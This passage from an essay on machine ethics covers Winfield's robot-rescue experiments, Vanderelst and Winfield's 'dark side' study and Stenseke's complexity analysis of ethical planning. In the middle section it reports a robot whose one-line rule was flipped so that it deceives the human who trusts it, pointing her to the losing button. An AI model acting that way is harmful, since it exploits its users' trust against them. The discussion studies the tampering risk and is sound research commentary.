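Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that does this in a very simple setting. The robot, called A, drives across an arena towards a goal while avoiding a hole. A second robot, H, stands in for a human who can't see the hole and is heading straight for it. Twice a second, A's control system simulates about 30 possible moves, predicts where both robots will be over the next ten seconds, and rates the danger to each robot.

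The researchers illustrate the ratings with four possible moves, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| **Ahead and left** | 0 | 10 |
| **Straight ahead** | 10 | 10 |
| **Ahead and right** | 4 | 4 |
| **Stand still** | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever robot A does, A chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here it turns right and risks a collision, because that is the only move that keeps the human out of the hole. A gives up its own safety to protect the human, which resembles self-constraint in Danielson's sense. But the rule ignores how much each side stands to lose, so as written it would send A into the hole to save a human from a slightly harder bump.

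A avoided the hole every time when it was alone, and it diverted H every time when H was the only one in danger. The researchers then added a second robot in need of rescue, H2, so that A would detect both dangers at about the same time. Winfield, in a blog post about the experiment (2014), gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| **Both** | 3 |
| **One** | 16 |
| **Neither** | 14 |

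Winfield points out that A had time to rescue at least one robot. But A sometimes set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned, and reached neither in time. The researchers had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists should write it and they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

This failure is less of a moral dilemma than it seems, because hardly any moral theory recommends saving nobody when you could save one person. Tossing a coin and sticking to the result would have been much better. The robot lacked persistence, because it chose again every half second and gave no weight to the rescue it had already begun. A program in a matrix game never has this problem, because its move is complete as soon as it returns an answer. Actions in the world take time, so an agent can make a series of defensible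 choices without completing any of the actions it chose.

The robot also relied on an overhead camera system to track everyone's position, on the experimenters to supply the location of the hole, and on a laptop to run the simulation. The simulation used a model of the arena programmed in advance, so A couldn't respond to any change in its surroundings. Winfield and colleagues describe the robot as "minimally ethical" and the experiment as a proof of principle, which seems right. They showed that a rule for putting someone else's safety first can control a physical machine in real time. They didn't test whether the robot could recognise a human, a hole or an injury.

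### Changing one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) asked in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* what else such a robot could do with the same abilities. They imagined a robot with X-ray vision helping its owner to beat a swindler at the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. They then acted out a version with two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall, and two buttons on the floor. One robot played the human, and the other was the assistant, which knew which button would win when the human didn't.

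The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. It predicted the result of each action and gave it one value for the human and another for itself. A single line of code then determined which value counted:

| Version | What it maximised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethical** | The human's value | Pointed to the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
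| **Competitive** | Its own value | Walked to the right button itself, sometimes blocking the human |
| **Aggressive** | Minus the human's value | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one |

The aggressive version gained nothing from its deception. It used the human's trust, which the ethical version also needed, to make her lose.

Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising, since helping and harming someone both require predicting what that person will do. They still conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. Any car can be hacked, but they argue that a short rule governing everything the car does is an especially convenient target. Encrypting the rule and having no user-adjustable settings would help, though they doubt that either would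 stop a determined attacker.

The paper's conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A driverless car has to predict what pedestrians will do in order to avoid them, whether or not it has an ethical rule, so leaving the rule out wouldn't remove the dangerous ability. The experiment gives a better reason to protect the line of code containing the rule than to omit it. Keeping the moral decision in one place also helps anyone who has to judge such a machine, because they can read it. Here they might notice that the formula counts only the owner's interests, so the robot would help her in the same way even if the man running the shell game were honest.

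### The cost of working out what is best

Robot A compared about 30 single moves at a time. Comparing plans of several actions is much harder, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) sets out by how much. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*². If the number grows like 2ⁿ, so that each additional item doubles the work, the problem is intractable.

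Suppose an agent wants to bring about the best outcome and can perform any selection from *n* actions, each at most once. If the effects simply added up, it could assess each action separately and perform the good ones, which takes *n* checks. But effects can interact. Two medicines may each help a patient and be dangerous together, so the agent has to check every combination. The order may matter too, since cleaning a wound and then bandaging it is better than the reverse. The number of possible plans rises as follows:

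| Available actions | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plans if order doesn't matter** | 15 | 1,023 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| **Plans if order matters** | 64 | 9,864,100 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10³² |

At a billion checks a second, an agent with 20 actions would need about 210 years to check every plan in every order. This assumes that it can look up the value of any plan in a single step, but a real agent also has to predict the consequences. Stenseke describes a version of the trolley problem, about a runaway trolley and the people in its path, in which the agent has to infer probabilities from a network of causes. Solving such networks exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known. Even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard.

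Following a rule takes much less computation. A program that always cooperates, or always defects, needs the same short time in every Prisoner's Dilemma. The work comes earlier, when somebody has to find a good rule and make sure the agent can recognise the situations it applies to.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is fair if "perfect" means always finding the best available outcome, but humans can't do this either, and people don't usually refuse to call them moral for that reason. Stenseke also acknowledges that an intractable problem may be easy when it is small. Four actions allow only 64 plans, even when order matters.

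However, even slightly longer plans can reach these limits. If robot A had considered visiting two of its 30 possible destinations in turn, it would have had 30 × 29 = 870 plans to simulate. At 30 plans every half second, this would take 14.5 seconds, even if a two-stage plan took no longer to simulate than a single move. In one failed run that Winfield and colleagues describe, the robot had already missed its chance to rescue anyone by 10.5 seconds.

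Limited resources sometimes make agents behave better. Stenseke cites the game theorist Abraham Neyman, who showed in 1985 that players can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds if their memories are too small to count that far. They can't work backwards from the last round because they can't tell when it has arrived. Tit for Tat's cooperation on move 200, the last move of each game in Axelrod's first tournament, had a similar cause.

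### Which claims are affected?

According to Zollman, Arnold distinguishes four uses for a simulation: showing that something is possible, exploring what might have caused a phenomenon, predicting, and explaining. Zollman complains that Arnold offers little criticism of the first two beyond calling many examples trivial. Danielson's programming claim is of the first kind, so one sound example is enough to establish it. The cooperation that Tit for Tat achieved elsewhere still counts even though Grim Trigger won among 26 automata, and robot A's rescues of H still count despite its 14 failures.

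A gap would count against the programming claim if it showed that the program never did what its builder reported, for example because of a bug, or if the moral verdict depended on a score that the check reversed. Someone who calls Tit for Tat moral because it outperforms defectors has to add "against these opponents", since the unconditional defector came first when Arnold added just one new entrant.

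The modelling claim is more open to challenge, because it depends on whether the game contains what makes the real situation a moral problem. If employees can leave a dishonest partner, a game that forces them to stay is the wrong model of their problem, however well the agents play it. A game that models a rescue as a single choice between two people is also wrong, because it leaves out the time in which the rescuer could hesitate. But these are faults in particular models, and a builder can correct them by adding an option to leave or a clock. A model of promise-keeping needs evidence about people, so the missing animal data is no objection to it.

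Failure to generalise mostly undermines claims other than Danielson's two. Axelrod's general advice depended on the results holding across opponents and payoffs, and his account of the trenches needed evidence that reciprocity produced the cooperation there. Putting a moral program in charge of a car requires far more than either: reliable perception, protection against tampering, and a decision before the car reaches a pedestrian.
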